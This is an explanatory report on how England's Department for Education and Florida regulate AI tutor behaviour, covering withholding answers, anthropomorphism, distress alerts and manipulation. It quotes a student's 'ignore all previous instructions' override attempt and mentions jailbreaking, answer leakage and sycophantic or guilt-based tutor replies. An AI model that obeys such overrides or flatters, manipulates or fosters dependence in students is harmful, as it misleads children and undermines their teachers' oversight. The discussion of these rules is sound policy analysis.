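# Education authorities' rules for how AI tutors must behave

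## What is an AI tutor, and who can tell it how to behave?

An AI tutor is software that converses with a student to teach, explain, set practice or give feedback. It runs on a generative AI model, a system that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and composes new text from them. Earlier teaching programs mostly used hints and corrections that their authors had written in advance, so a school board could in principle have read everything a program might show a child. Nobody can do that with an AI tutor, because it composes each reply when the student's message arrives, and two students who ask the same thing may get different replies.

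Education authorities have begun to set rules for how AI tutors behave. Depending on the place, a tutor should withhold the answer until the student has tried, avoid acting like a friend, avoid flattery, or notice distress and alert an adult. A behavior mandate is a requirement like these on what an AI system does in conversation. Some behavior mandates are law and many are only advice, depending on who issued them and whom they apply to.

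### From the model to the classroom

Three organizations are usually involved in providing an AI tutor. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the underlying language model. The supplier, an education technology company, pays for access to that model and builds a product around it. The school or district signs a contract with the supplier, opens accounts for its students and switches features on or off.

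The supplier builds much of what makes the product a tutor. It writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the student does not normally see. It adds curriculum material, perhaps the textbook passage or the worked solution for the exercise on the screen. It also runs filters that check the student's message before it reaches the model and the model's reply before it reaches the student. When the student presses "send," the supplier's software sends the model the system prompt, the curriculum material, the conversation so far and the new message together.

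An invented example shows how much the system prompt can change a chatbot's response. An eighth grader has this homework problem: an adult ticket to the school play costs $4 more than a student ticket, and three adult tickets and five student tickets together cost $60, so what does a student ticket cost? The student pastes it into a chatbot that has no instructions about teaching. The model lets *s* be the price of a student ticket, writes 3(*s* + 4) + 5*s* = 60, simplifies that to 8*s* = 48 and answers $6. The student copies down the answer and moves on.

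Now a supplier gives the same model a system prompt saying that the user is in eighth grade and that the model should give one hint at a time and never state the answer before the student has made an attempt. The student pastes in the same problem, and this time the model asks what an adult ticket costs if a student ticket costs *s* dollars. The student types *s* + 4. The model then asks for an equation covering all eight tickets, and the student writes 3*s* + 4 + 5*s* = 60 and gets $7. The model suggests trying $7 in the original problem, where the tickets come to $68 instead of $60. The student then either spots the missing parentheses or gets annoyed and types "just tell me."

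How an AI tutor responds when a student says "just tell me" depends heavily on the model developer. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft of the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, includes almost exactly this case. In the example, the standing instructions set up a math tutor for a ninth grader that may give hints but no full solutions. The student orders the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve a problem about the dimensions of a garden. OpenAI prefers a reply that invites the student to help turn the description into an equation, and marks as wrong a reply that starts solving the problem.

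The example illustrates a principle OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the "developer" who builds on the model (in a school, the supplier), then those of the user. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still has levels of authority, and under it the model should follow instructions from developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer reply.

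A supplier can promise that its tutor will withhold answers partly because a model developer decided that the supplier's instructions should take priority over the student's. That is a fairly weak basis for a legal requirement. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that models learn from data and do not run on explicit rules. A system prompt makes coaching likely but does not guarantee it. When a tutor gives away a solution it should have withheld, this is called answer leakage.

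In *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards, England's Department for Education accepts that some standards "need to be met further up the supply chain" but makes the supplier responsible for assuring that they are. The supplier is therefore responsible for such failures even though it did not train the model and usually cannot inspect it. It can still test the product, rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or change to another model. A school sees only the replies, the settings and whatever the supplier chooses to disclose.

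The chain is sometimes less simple than this. *From ChatGPT to Canva* (Ata, 2026) reports that the education ministry of the United Arab Emirates listed 12 AI tools for classrooms in November 2026, including ChatGPT and Gemini. With products like these, the model developer is also the supplier. A school can also acquire an AI tutor without choosing one, when a company adds a chatbot to software the school already uses. New York City officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 such programs but did not name them, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

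### Rules on use, on data and on behavior

Only a small part of what education authorities have written about AI in schools covers how the AI must behave. Most of their rules concern use (who may use a tool, at what age, and for which tasks) or data (what the tool collects, where the data goes, and how long it is kept).

The guidance that New York City's school system issued in March 2026 is mostly of these two kinds. Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* describes how it sorts uses by traffic-light color. Red covers decisions about discipline, graduation or placement in advanced classes, as well as writing individualized plans for students with disabilities. Student use for research, exploration and creative projects is yellow, which tells principals and teachers to proceed with caution. On data, the city bars companies from training models on student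 information and puts every tool through a ten-step privacy review. Officials conceded that the review did not assess whether a tool was biased or worked in the classroom, so a tutor that does students' homework for them could presumably pass.

Florida's new rule on AI in schools contains a behavior mandate in the strict sense. The amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, set out in the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, bars districts from having policies that deploy AI designed, marketed or configured to simulate friendship with a student. The document also contains rules on use, such as extra review of tools for the youngest grades, and on data, such as a ban on selling student information.

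The three kinds of rule require different evidence to check. For a rule on use, a district can check its account records. For a rule on data, it can check the contract and the supplier's security documents. For a rule on behavior, somebody has to read real conversations or stage artificial ones, and a tutor that withheld the answer in one conversation may give it away in the next. Without stored conversations, a district would have to rely largely on what the supplier says, but other rules sometimes provide the evidence it needs. Florida's amendment requires tools to keep records of student interactions for at least 30 days. The stated purpose of this data rule is to give parents access, but it also lets districts review the interactions for accuracy and age-appropriate feedback.

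Florida's amendment covers generative AI software that "an educational entity" makes available to a student for purposes such as instruction, tutoring, practice or feedback. A general chatbot that a student opens at home on a personal phone seems to fall outside the rule, even though it serves the same purposes.

### Who makes the rules, and how far they bind

The instruments differ a good deal in force, and an instrument that binds a school may leave the supplier untouched.

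| Instrument | Usual issuer | Force on a school | Force on a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | National ministry, state education department, district | Advice, unless a law or the school's own district makes it compulsory | None of its own, though buyers may ask for compliance |
| Statute | National parliament, state legislature | Binding where it gives schools a duty | Binding only where it gives suppliers a duty |
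| Regulation | State board of education, under powers from a statute | Binding on the districts it covers | Often indirect, through what districts may approve |
| Purchase conditions | District or school | Binding on the staff who buy | Binding by contract |
| Approved list | Ministry, state or district | Binding if schools may use nothing else | None, but a supplier left off the list may lose sales |
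| Ban or moratorium (a time-limited ban) | District or legislature | Binding | None directly, but the product loses its users |

England's standards are guidance, which Chantler-Hicks describes as "non-statutory" in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*. They apply only in England because each nation of the United Kingdom runs its own education system, as a minister noted in an April 2026 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026). Some parts of the document nevertheless rest on law. The ministry cites the data protection and online safety acts, which suppliers must obey anyway, beside the clauses on privacy and filtering, but it cites no law beside those on withholding answers. A supplier that misuses a child's data can therefore face legal trouble, while one whose tutor gives away answers is only going against guidance.

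That may change. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026 ministers announced a government-run certification scheme for education technology, and that participation may become a legal requirement if too few suppliers join. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools. A week later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported that the education minister Paul Waugh had taken a position that seems hard to reconcile with certifying tutors. A minister's remark has no legal force, but a supplier deciding whether to invest in compliance will notice it.

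In the United States, states and their school districts make most of the rules. *Legislative Tracker* (2026), from the Georgetown University think tank FutureEd, counted 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states as of June 10, 2026, of which 11 had become law. The new laws on oversight mostly direct public bodies. Idaho's S.B. 1227 directs the state education department to write a framework for generative AI, including purchasing safeguards, and districts must then adopt policies that match it. Oklahoma's S.B. 1734 requires every district to have a written AI policy before the 2027–28 school year. Maryland's S.B. 720 affects suppliers more directly because it supports the evaluation and certification of AI tools and ties purchasing to state guidance.

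Some bills proposed stronger enforcement. South Carolina's H.B. 5253 would let parents seek damages or a court order, and West Virginia's H.B. 5205 would impose a state model policy on any district that failed to adopt a compliant policy by July 2027. FutureEd still listed both as bills in June.

When a legislature does not impose a duty on AI companies, schools can be given one instead, as happened in Florida. A measure that would have placed restrictions and requirements on AI companies failed in the 2026 session, although Governor Ron DeSantis had made it a priority (WGCU, *New requirement given to Florida's schools*, 2026). The state's education department used its authority over school districts to direct them to add AI to their existing internet safety policies.

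The Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026) cites the existing statutes that gave the board the power to require this, and News From The States did not expect the rule to need the legislature's ratification. The board considered the rule at its September 16 meeting, and *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026) reported the next day that the board had approved it. District and charter school boards have until July 1, 2027 to adopt and carry out their own policies. The rule affects a supplier only when it asks a district to approve its tool. The supplier must then disclose the tool's known instructional limitations and any independent evaluations of it.

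Districts are the smallest of these authorities, but they sign the contracts. A district can refuse to buy a tutor that gives away answers, or it can prohibit this in the contract, so that a supplier whose tutor does it is in breach. Some districts may not have the staff to draft such a clause. ClickOrlando's *AI in Central Florida classrooms* (2026) found nine neighboring districts each drawing up its own policy, and a school board member in one of them compared the work to "building a plane while flying."

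An approved list takes less work to draft. Pasco County, also in Florida, had cleared eight systems by April 2026, according to the Pineapple Report's *Pasco schools outline AI rules before unlocking program for students*. But a list names products, and a product can keep its name while a new system prompt or model changes how it behaves. A ban avoids this problem by removing the tool. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that New York and Los Angeles chose bans for the 2026–27 school year.

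### Timeline

- **Early 2023:** New York City temporarily bans AI chatbots, ChatGPT among them, on school networks and devices.
- **January 22, 2025:** England's ministry publishes its first product safety expectations, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), as guidance.
- **January 19, 2026:** The ministry updates them as standards, still guidance, with new sections on cognitive and emotional development, mental health and manipulation.
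- **March 2026:** New York City issues its traffic-light guidance on AI in schools.
- **Early September 2026:** New York City bans student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, and Los Angeles bars all students from AI tools.
- **Mid-September 2026:** Florida's State Board of Education approves its AI rule, which districts must carry out by July 1, 2027.
- **November 10, 2026:** Ministers announce a government-run certification scheme for England, not yet in operation.
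- **November 28, 2026:** Gulf News reports the United Arab Emirates' list of 12 AI tools for classrooms.

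## What does England expect of an AI tutor?

England's product safety standards for generative AI contain the most detailed rules for AI behavior that an education authority has written so far. Four of the document's 13 headings cover how a product interacts with students. The Department for Education added those four in January 2026. Until then, its guidance mostly covered harmful content, security and data.

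### From "expectations" to "standards"

Work on the guidance began in 2024. According to the slides in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026), officials reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and held a ministerial roundtable with technology companies. On January 22, 2025 they published "expectations" under seven headings: filtering, monitoring and reporting, security, privacy and data protection, intellectual property, design and testing, and governance. The department described these as focused on outcomes and left the methods to suppliers. Nothing in them concerned teaching, so a tutor that solved every homework problem on request could have met all seven if it filtered harmful content, logged its conversations and protected the data.

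Later in 2025, officials interviewed more experts and reviewed the literature again. More than 1,000 students, aged roughly 10 to 18, also gave their views in workshops held between November 1 and December 15 in 23 schools and other settings across England. Davies's *Generative AI in Education* describes how groups learned about AI, voted on statements and picked their favorite and least favorite tools. Connected by Data, which organized the workshops, had developed the first ten statements with the ministry, and students added others as they went along.

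The groups agreed almost unanimously that somebody should officially check and approve AI tools before schools use them, even if that meant waiting longer for the latest models. A clear majority wanted AI tutors to be unable to discuss personal matters, such as friendships or family problems, with students. Students disliked the idea of software pretending to have feelings, though some thought a little encouragement could help. They asked for a "school mode," and some suggested step-by-step help instead of direct answers, tools that show when an answer is uncertain, and daily time limits.

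Much of this appears in the January 2026 text, and *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) calls the dialogues a powerful mandate for it. It is hard to tell how much the students changed the text. The workshops ended only five weeks before publication, and because the ministry had helped write the opening statements, some of the agreement may reflect what officials already had in mind. Teachmate (2026), a supplier, reports that its chief executive and chief technology officer also worked with the ministry to refine the text. Students were most united in wanting an official check before products are used, but the ministry instead published guidance and left suppliers to assure their own products.

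Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, announced the new text at a London summit on January 19, 2026. It replaced "expectations" with "standards" in the title and dropped the sentence that let suppliers choose their methods. Two of the six new headings are mainly descriptive. Under them, a supplier states what its product is for and picks its uses from a list, which puts "personal tutors and chatbots" under "digital assistant."

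The Department for Education gave two reasons for the update: changes to the Online Safety Act and emerging risks from generative AI. Under filtering, a single sentence about the act has grown into a passage on risk assessments and age checks. The risks account for the four headings on behavior, and Phillipson gave a reason for each in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*. She said that students learn when they make a real effort before getting help. She also said that software that mimics human social cues can lead children to trust it and confide in it in unhealthy ways, and that research had confirmed this, though she did not name any studies. Her other two reasons were that high-profile cases had raised the possibility of a link between chatbots and self-harm, and that persuasive design can keep children on screens for longer than their education requires.

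### Cognitive development: the answer comes last

England's Department for Education is worried about "cognitive deskilling," meaning that students lose abilities, or never acquire them, because software does the work. It expects products not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should use progressive disclosure, starting with a hint or a partial step and adding detail gradually. Before explaining anything, the tutor should ask the student to try a first step, describe what they already understand, or answer a question about one part of the problem. It should show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt." The department allows exceptions in specific cases and gives one example, reviewing prior knowledge.

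Another clause covers products with several modes, such as software that may coach a student through an essay in one mode and write summaries on request in another. The ministry expects "friction," or a teacher's approval, before a student can move from coaching or testing to a mode where full solutions are easier to get. Without this requirement, a student could leave the coaching with one click.

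A supplier could try to avoid this rule by labelling its chatbot a writing aid. The heading lists the kinds of product the rule applies to, and research and writing aids are not among them, although they are in the equivalent lists for emotional development and mental health. The ministry says the list is not complete, but the supplier could still argue that its chatbot does not have to withhold anything.

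The ministry also expects products to detect and report cognitive offloading, which means handing to the tool the thinking that the student was meant to do. Its examples are all things a student does on the screen:

- clicking a button that reveals the solution
- pasting text into an answer box
- accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills in most of the answer
- choosing an option such as "complete this for me"

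Teachers should get figures for how often students ask the tool to do the work and how much of the work it does. The second figure should reveal if a tutor gives away solutions before students have tried, so the supplier has to build a product that reports its own failures.

The other clauses are about the supplier, which should consult educators, psychologists, child safety experts and AI ethicists, train its technical staff in child safety, and have experts monitor how the tool affects students' development. It should also publish a "child-development impact plan" with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. A supplier that did this properly would tell the public how it thinks its tutor affects children's learning and how it intends to find out. This may be the most demanding clause under the heading, and it is one of the few where an outsider can easily see whether the supplier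 has done anything.

### Emotional and social development: software that does not pose as a person

The Department for Education expects suppliers to avoid anthropomorphic design, which covers names, avatars, wording or conduct that suggest software is a person or has feelings. Products should not use I-statements such as "I think." They should use what the department calls function-based phrasing, such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data." They should also not have a name, character or avatar that could give an impression of personhood. The exception is role-play that has a time limit and a teaching purpose and is clearly set apart on the screen. A French tutor could therefore play a waiter called Luc who takes the student's order, as long as it drops the character when the exercise ends.

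This would change many products, because general chatbots use "I" all the time and a tutor built on one will do the same unless the supplier prevents it. Read literally, the clause rules out "I can't give you the answer yet." Davies suspected in January that many tools already in schools would not meet the new standards, and pointed out that suppliers build on models tuned toward flattery and fast answers.

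Under the next clauses, a tutor should not try to become close to the student or start conversations about personal or emotionally sensitive subjects. It should avoid lines like "You can trust me" or "No one else will understand," which could cut a child off from other people. It should occasionally remind the student that AI cannot replace human relationships, perhaps by suggesting a classmate or teacher who could help with the question.

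Products should also have time limits by default. The software first encourages the student to take a break. If the student reaches a hard limit, the software ends the session and locks them out until a teacher or administrator resets it. A teacher can override the limit but has to record a reason. The ministry does not specify the number of minutes, so a supplier could presumably set a limit that few students reach.

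The tutor should not try to keep a student who wants to leave, for instance by changing how it replies. It also should not ask question after question unless there is a clear teaching purpose. The exception is necessary because the cognitive development clauses more or less require a tutor to keep asking questions.

Finally, the software should monitor students by recording how long each one uses it and looking for repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session, and disclosures about feelings or family, though it should never invite students to confide in it. Teachers should get a report on each student's level of engagement. When a pattern suggests emotional dependence or a risk to the child, the software should notify the safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The ministry tries to limit the privacy risk by telling suppliers to store as little data as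 possible, restrict who sees it and use it for nothing else.

### Mental health: noticing distress and telling someone

The Department for Education lists the signs of distress that a product should detect. Some can appear in a single message: a mention of suicide or self-harm, a reference to a condition such as depression or psychosis, other negative emotional language, or a phrase such as "no one will help." Others appear only over time, such as spikes in night-time use, a sudden increase in requests for help, and repeated refusal to end sessions.

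A system prompt cannot do all of this. The model may detect an alarming sentence in the current conversation, but it cannot detect that the student was also online at 2 a.m. on Monday and Tuesday unless the supplier's software records this and passes it on. The supplier therefore has to build a separate monitoring system. It also has to deal with false alarms. For example, a student writing an essay about a novel whose narrator has depression will mention a listed condition in nearly every message.

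When the product detects distress, its milder response should be "soft signposting" to support pages suitable for the student's age, and its stronger response should be a flag to the safeguarding lead. The supplier largely decides which signs should trigger which response. Under the monitoring heading, the product should require the school to enter its safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, and should confirm them before anyone can use the product. It should then send high-risk alerts to that person within an agreed time.

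The ministry wants the tutor's language in these moments to be "non-validating and non-pathologising." Presumably this means the tutor should neither agree with a student who thinks everything is hopeless nor suggest a diagnosis. It should always direct the student to human help, such as a teacher, relative, friend or crisis service, and never encourage secrecy. Suppliers should involve child mental health specialists in the design and publish a protocol for handling a crisis.

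The requirements under this heading could conflict with the time limits late at night. A student who reaches the hard limit at 11 p.m. is locked out until a member of staff resets the limit, yet that student's late hours and unwillingness to stop may be signs of distress. A careful supplier would show the support page and send the flag before the session closes.

### Manipulation: no flattery, guilt or false confidence

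This is the only one of the four headings that also covers tools for teachers. The Department for Education expects products to avoid sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Its example is "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" Products should not deceive users or express unjustified confidence. They should not use peer pressure ("Your peers have already completed this task"), motivate students through guilt or fear, or threaten them with a loss for not finishing something.

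Small, transparent rewards with an educational justification, such as a completion badge, are acceptable, but rewards tied to a student's personal worth, social status or grades are not. A product should also not prolong use to increase revenue, steer users toward paid options through biased wording or layout, mix advertising into its teaching, or trick people into actions they did not intend.

### A worked example: "just give me x"

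Suppose a student has to solve 3*x* + 7 = 22 and types "just give me x." The replies below are invented, but each is based on a clause of the standards.

The answer is 5, but a tutor that just says so breaks the main clause on cognitive development. An acceptable first reply would be: "This tool starts with hints. The left side is 3*x* plus 7. What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 7?" The hint is the first stage of progressive disclosure. The question follows from the clause on asking for input before giving answers, and "this tool" replaces "I" because of the clause on function-based phrasing. The software should also record that the student asked it once to do their thinking and that it did not.

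The student types "idk just tell me." This isn't a genuine attempt, so the tutor still holds back the solution, but under progressive disclosure the second hint can reveal more than the first: "Subtracting 7 from both sides leaves 3*x* on the left. What does it leave on the right?" Under the manipulation heading, the tutor cannot use peer pressure ("Everyone else has finished this one"), guilt ("Your teacher will be disappointed") or the threat of a loss ("you will lose your points"). If the student gives up and tries to open the product's research mode, the friction clause applies, so the software should put up an obstacle or ask for a teacher's approval.

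Now the student writes "3x = 29," having added 7 to the right side instead of subtracting it. This looks like a genuine attempt, and the standards allow two different replies. The tutor can keep coaching: "29 is 22 plus 7. Subtracting 7 from the left side means subtracting 7 from the right side too. What is 22 minus 7?" Or it can show the whole solution, 3*x* = 15 and therefore *x* = 5, because the clause requires an attempt but not a correct one. A supplier may have good reasons for either choice, but students who discover that any mistake gets them the full solution will soon make mistakes on purpose.

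If the coaching works, the student replies "15, so x = 5." The tutor can say "Correct. 3 times 5 is 15, and 15 plus 7 is 22." It can sound certain because the check proves the answer, and the clause on confidence is aimed at unfounded certainty. "Brilliant, you're a natural at algebra!" would be flattery, but "Subtracting the 7 first left a simple division" seems to be allowed because it comments on what the student did.

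Suppose that after the second hint the student instead writes "im so dumb, no one will help me," which contains one of the isolation phrases on the ministry's list. The tutor should then pause the algebra and reply, "A teacher or someone at home can help with this, and with how you are feeling. This page lists other people you can contact." This directs the student to people without agreeing that the student is dumb or hinting at a disorder. "I'm always here for you" would be wrong because it uses "I" and encourages the student to depend on the software. Whether the safeguarding lead also gets an alert depends on how the supplier has set up the tiers. One frustrated line during homework might call only for the support page, but the same line at 1 a.m. for the third night running should probably reach an adult.

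The tutor might answer "5" at once in one situation, when the equation comes up in the middle of a physics problem and the student learned to solve such equations years before. A supplier could then rely on the exception for prior knowledge. But the tutor would need to know whether the student had that knowledge, and a student who says "I already know how to do this" may not be telling the truth.

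### The older headings

The clauses on filtering and security are meant to keep students away from harmful material. The Department for Education expects filters to work throughout a conversation, across languages, images and misspellings, and on a student's own device when they log in through a school account. Filters should also take account of age and special educational needs. In 2025 a supplier could rely on a separate filter that ran on top of its product, but since January 2026 the department has wanted the filter inside the product, so that schools buy a product that works as a whole.

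Monitoring depends on a log of what students type and what the model replies. The software should use this log to alert staff when a student seeks or reaches harmful content, or discloses something that suggests a risk to their safety. When it blocks content, it should tell the student why in age-appropriate language. It should also produce reports that non-expert staff can understand without much extra work, which may be difficult because the newer headings add so much to them.

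On security, products should resist "jailbreaking," in which users word requests to get around a model's restrictions. This clause refers to prohibited material, and it is not clear that a withheld algebra solution counts. Under another clause, products should also be protected against unauthorized changes that could reprogram them. That clause is more relevant to tutors, because a student who persuades a tutor to drop its standing instructions comes fairly close to making such a change. Other, more routine provisions cover passwords, bug fixes and permission levels for different users.

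In the testing clauses, the ministry asks suppliers to do "sufficient" testing with a realistic range of users, including children, and to test every new version or model before release. The product should also "consistently perform as intended." The ministry does not set a pass mark or say how many conversations a supplier should test.

Under governance, a supplier should assess the risks of each product, have a formal complaints procedure and make its policies on safety decisions available. It should not exaggerate what its tools can do, and should have evidence for its claims. It may not train models on student data without a lawful basis, or on student work without permission from the owner (or from a parent, if the owner is under 18).

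### What legal force the standards have

The Department for Education addresses its guidance to developers and suppliers, but says schools and colleges may also find it helpful when judging products. It usually writes "we expect." The first sentence under each of the seven headings from 2025 uses "must," while those under the four headings on behavior use "should" or "we expect." Neither "must" nor "should" creates a legal duty in a document of this kind.

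Ministers and officials have sometimes used firmer language elsewhere. *Schools* (Bailey, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament on January 27, described the standards as safeguards that AI developers "must meet." The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), a staff training course that the ministry last updated in May 2026, says schools should always follow them. A supplier or head teacher who read only these could easily mistake the standards for law.

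In a debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, the government rejected amendments that would have introduced clear standards for classroom technology, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. The government said only that it would "consider consulting" on a certification scheme for generative AI tools.

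For most of the older headings, the Department for Education lists laws that following the standards may help a supplier or school obey. The Children's code in this table is the data protection regulator's code on designing online services that children use, and UK GDPR is the country's general data protection regulation.

| Heading | In the 2025 text? | Main laws and codes the ministry cites |
|---|---|---|
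| Stated purpose | No | None |
| Educational use cases | No | None |
| Filtering | Yes | Online Safety Act 2023; public sector equality duty |
| Monitoring and reporting | Yes | UK GDPR; Children's code |
| Security | Yes | Computer Misuse Act 1990 |
| Privacy and data protection | Yes | Data Protection Act 2018; UK GDPR; Children's code |
| Intellectual property | Yes | Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 |
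| Design and testing | Yes | Equality Act 2010; General Product Safety Regulations 2005; UK GDPR; Children's code |
| Governance | Yes | Data Protection Act 2018; UK GDPR; Children's code |
| Cognitive development | No | None |
| Emotional and social development | No | None |
| Mental health | No | None |
| Manipulation | No | None |

The law still applies to the four behavior headings with blank entries. A supplier that records how often a child talks about family problems is handling personal data, so data protection law applies whether or not the ministry mentions it. A supplier that monitors students' feelings carelessly may be in more legal trouble than one that does not monitor them at all. Alerts about a child at risk have the firmest support, because the ministry already asks for them under the older monitoring heading and links them to *Keeping children safe in education*, the child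 protection guidance that schools follow.

Even the Online Safety Act covers only some tutors. It applies to generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. A tutor that only composes replies from its model and the supplier's curriculum material seems to fall outside it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) confirms that standalone chatbots of this kind are not covered. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives the government power to close this gap, and a consultation on how to use that power runs from December 8, 2026 to January 26, 2027. The proposals concern illegal content, so they would not turn the clauses on hints or flattery into law.

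### Changes since January 2026

The text of January 19, 2026 still appears to be current. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* treated it as current in September, when it invited people to send in imagined examples of products that meet the standards, products that fail them, and edge cases that raise questions of interpretation. The university was collecting these for the ministry to help people understand what the standards mean in practice. By then, suppliers had had the text for eight months, and the government had already chosen six companies in June to develop AI tutoring tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

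The wording may change once the ministry decides how to certify products. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported on November 3 that the government was working on a code of practice for education technology. The consultation on certification followed a week later. Under the proposed rules, companies would have to design products to minimize the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children, according to Tes. The Department for Education still listed the consultation as open in early December, so the requirement is only a proposal for now.

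## What do American states require, and of whom?

England addresses its standards to suppliers, who can ignore any that aren't backed by law. American states have passed binding rules, but nearly all of them apply to schools. Florida's rule contains the most about how an AI tutor behaves. The state adopted it only after its legislature twice failed to pass a bill that would have put some of the duties on companies.

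### How Florida came to have a rule

Florida's Senate Bill 482 was a broad bill on artificial intelligence, and senators added its education provisions at the last committee stop, according to the Miami Herald. The committee's version, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), would have required schools to notify parents before giving a student a login and to let parents opt out. It would also have placed a duty on the "operator," meaning whoever runs the tool and holds the student's information. An operator that supplied student accounts to a school would have had to let parents view them, either through read-only access or by answering a written request within 30 days.

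The Florida Senate passed the bill 35–2 on March 4, 2026, but it died in the House on March 13 without a vote (Florida Senate, 2026).

Governor DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session in April, and Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the proposal as SB 2-D. That version would also have kept AI instructional tools from students below sixth grade, with exceptions (Florida Senate, *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement*, 2026). The Florida Senate's *Senator Amendment* (2026) had proposed a similar grade limit for SB 482. On April 28, Costeines (2026) reported in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* that the Senate had passed the new bill 37–1. The same day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* that House Speaker Daniel Perez would not take up the issue because nobody had filed a bill on it before the session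 began. Perez also argued that AI policy belonged at the federal level, according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*.

The state's education department then pursued the school provisions on its own and scheduled a workshop on a draft rule for June 22, as WGCU reported. The State Board of Education approved the rule on September 16, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). The amended Rule 6A-1.0957 is therefore an adopted regulation, although its deadline for school boards is not until July 2027.

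The rule's clauses on companionship come almost word for word from the bill, but the rule uses them as a prohibition, while the bill used them in a definition. The committee's version of SB 482 defined an AI instructional tool as teaching software *not* designed to simulate friendship, so software that did simulate friendship would have been exempt from the duties to notify parents and let them opt out. The rule also replaces the opt-out with an opt-in and requires records of conversations, which the bill expressly did not require. It is stricter than the bill on most points, but it leaves out private schools and places no duty on the companies.

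### What Florida expects of a tutor

Every clause in the rule about how AI tools must behave instructs a school board on its own policy. The policy must "ensure" that the tools are accurate, transparent, viewpoint neutral and accessible to people with disabilities, and that they follow the state's academic standards. The text that the Florida Department of Education put before the board defines "parent" and "student" but not "accurate" or "viewpoint neutral."

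No tutor built on a generative model is right every time, so a district that took "accurate" literally could not approve any of them. The rule sets no acceptable error rate, so each board will have to decide how many errors it can tolerate. Neutrality may cause more arguments. A tutor can set out both sides of whether the United States should have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. But if a student asks whether the earth is 6,000 years old, the accurate answer is no, and a parent who believes otherwise could call that a breach of neutrality.

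The policy must also ensure that tools do not subject students to "undisclosed behavior monitoring, social scoring, or psychological profiling." It is unclear whether "undisclosed" applies to the whole list or only to monitoring. If it applies to the whole list, a supplier may profile students psychologically as long as it discloses this; otherwise, the rule forbids profiling altogether. The difference matters to a supplier that also sells in England, where the standards call for software to look for signs of emotional dependence in each student. On the stricter reading, the supplier might have to switch that feature off in Florida.

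The clauses on companionship stand in a separate paragraph. Boards may not adopt policies that deploy AI "designed, marketed, or configured" to do any of the following:

- meet a student's social or emotional needs, including through social emotional learning (lessons in skills such as managing feelings and getting along with others)
- simulate friendship, companionship or an emotional relationship with a student
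- use relationship-building or anthropomorphic features in order to keep the student interacting

"Marketed" is the easiest of these words to apply, because a district can read the supplier's brochure. "Configured" could cover a system prompt, or perhaps a teacher's own settings. But all three words concern what somebody intended, and a general-purpose model can act like a friend without anyone intending it. If a tutor tells a lonely seventh grader "I'm your friend", the supplier can answer that it never designed, marketed or configured the tutor to do that.

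Florida's rule on anthropomorphic features is narrower than England's, which discourages them whatever the motive, except in role-play. Florida bars them only when their purpose is to keep students using the tutor. A tutor with a cartoon owl and a first name is probably acceptable in Florida if these are just decoration, and a district that wanted to prove otherwise would need evidence of the supplier's motives.

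Florida's rule bans meeting emotional needs, so a cautious supplier might worry that a kind reply to a distressed student comes close to doing that. Unlike England's, the rule doesn't require tutors to direct such a student to an adult. Sending the student to a teacher should still be safe, since a tutor that does so is hardly designed to meet the need itself, but some suppliers will probably ask a district to confirm this in writing.

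The rule's clause on academic integrity deals with students rather than AI tutors. Districts must address plagiarism and permitted classroom use, check that students wrote their own work, and, where appropriate, let them show what they know without AI. The rule has no provision on withholding answers, which England's standards address first, so teachers are left to find out afterward if a tutor has done a student's homework.

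State colleges have a similar rule. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida approves AI classroom rules requiring parental consent, new student safeguards* (2026) reports that officials approved rules for the colleges along with those for schools. Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D* (2026) described the draft in August. It left the trustees of each of the 28 colleges to write a policy and included nearly the same clauses on friendship. Many college students are adults, so Florida evidently regards simulated friendship in education as a danger to adults too.

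### Consent, records and reports

Most of the rule's remaining clauses set procedures for districts. When a district approves a tool, it must tell parents in plain language the tool's name, which grades and subjects will use it, and how students will interact with it. If students will use the tool directly, parents must opt them in; Saunders reported that the rule the board approved includes this requirement. The district must also offer the other students an alternative of comparable quality without AI. A district that buys an AI tutor for algebra therefore needs a second way to provide algebra practice for as long as any parents refuse or don't return the form.

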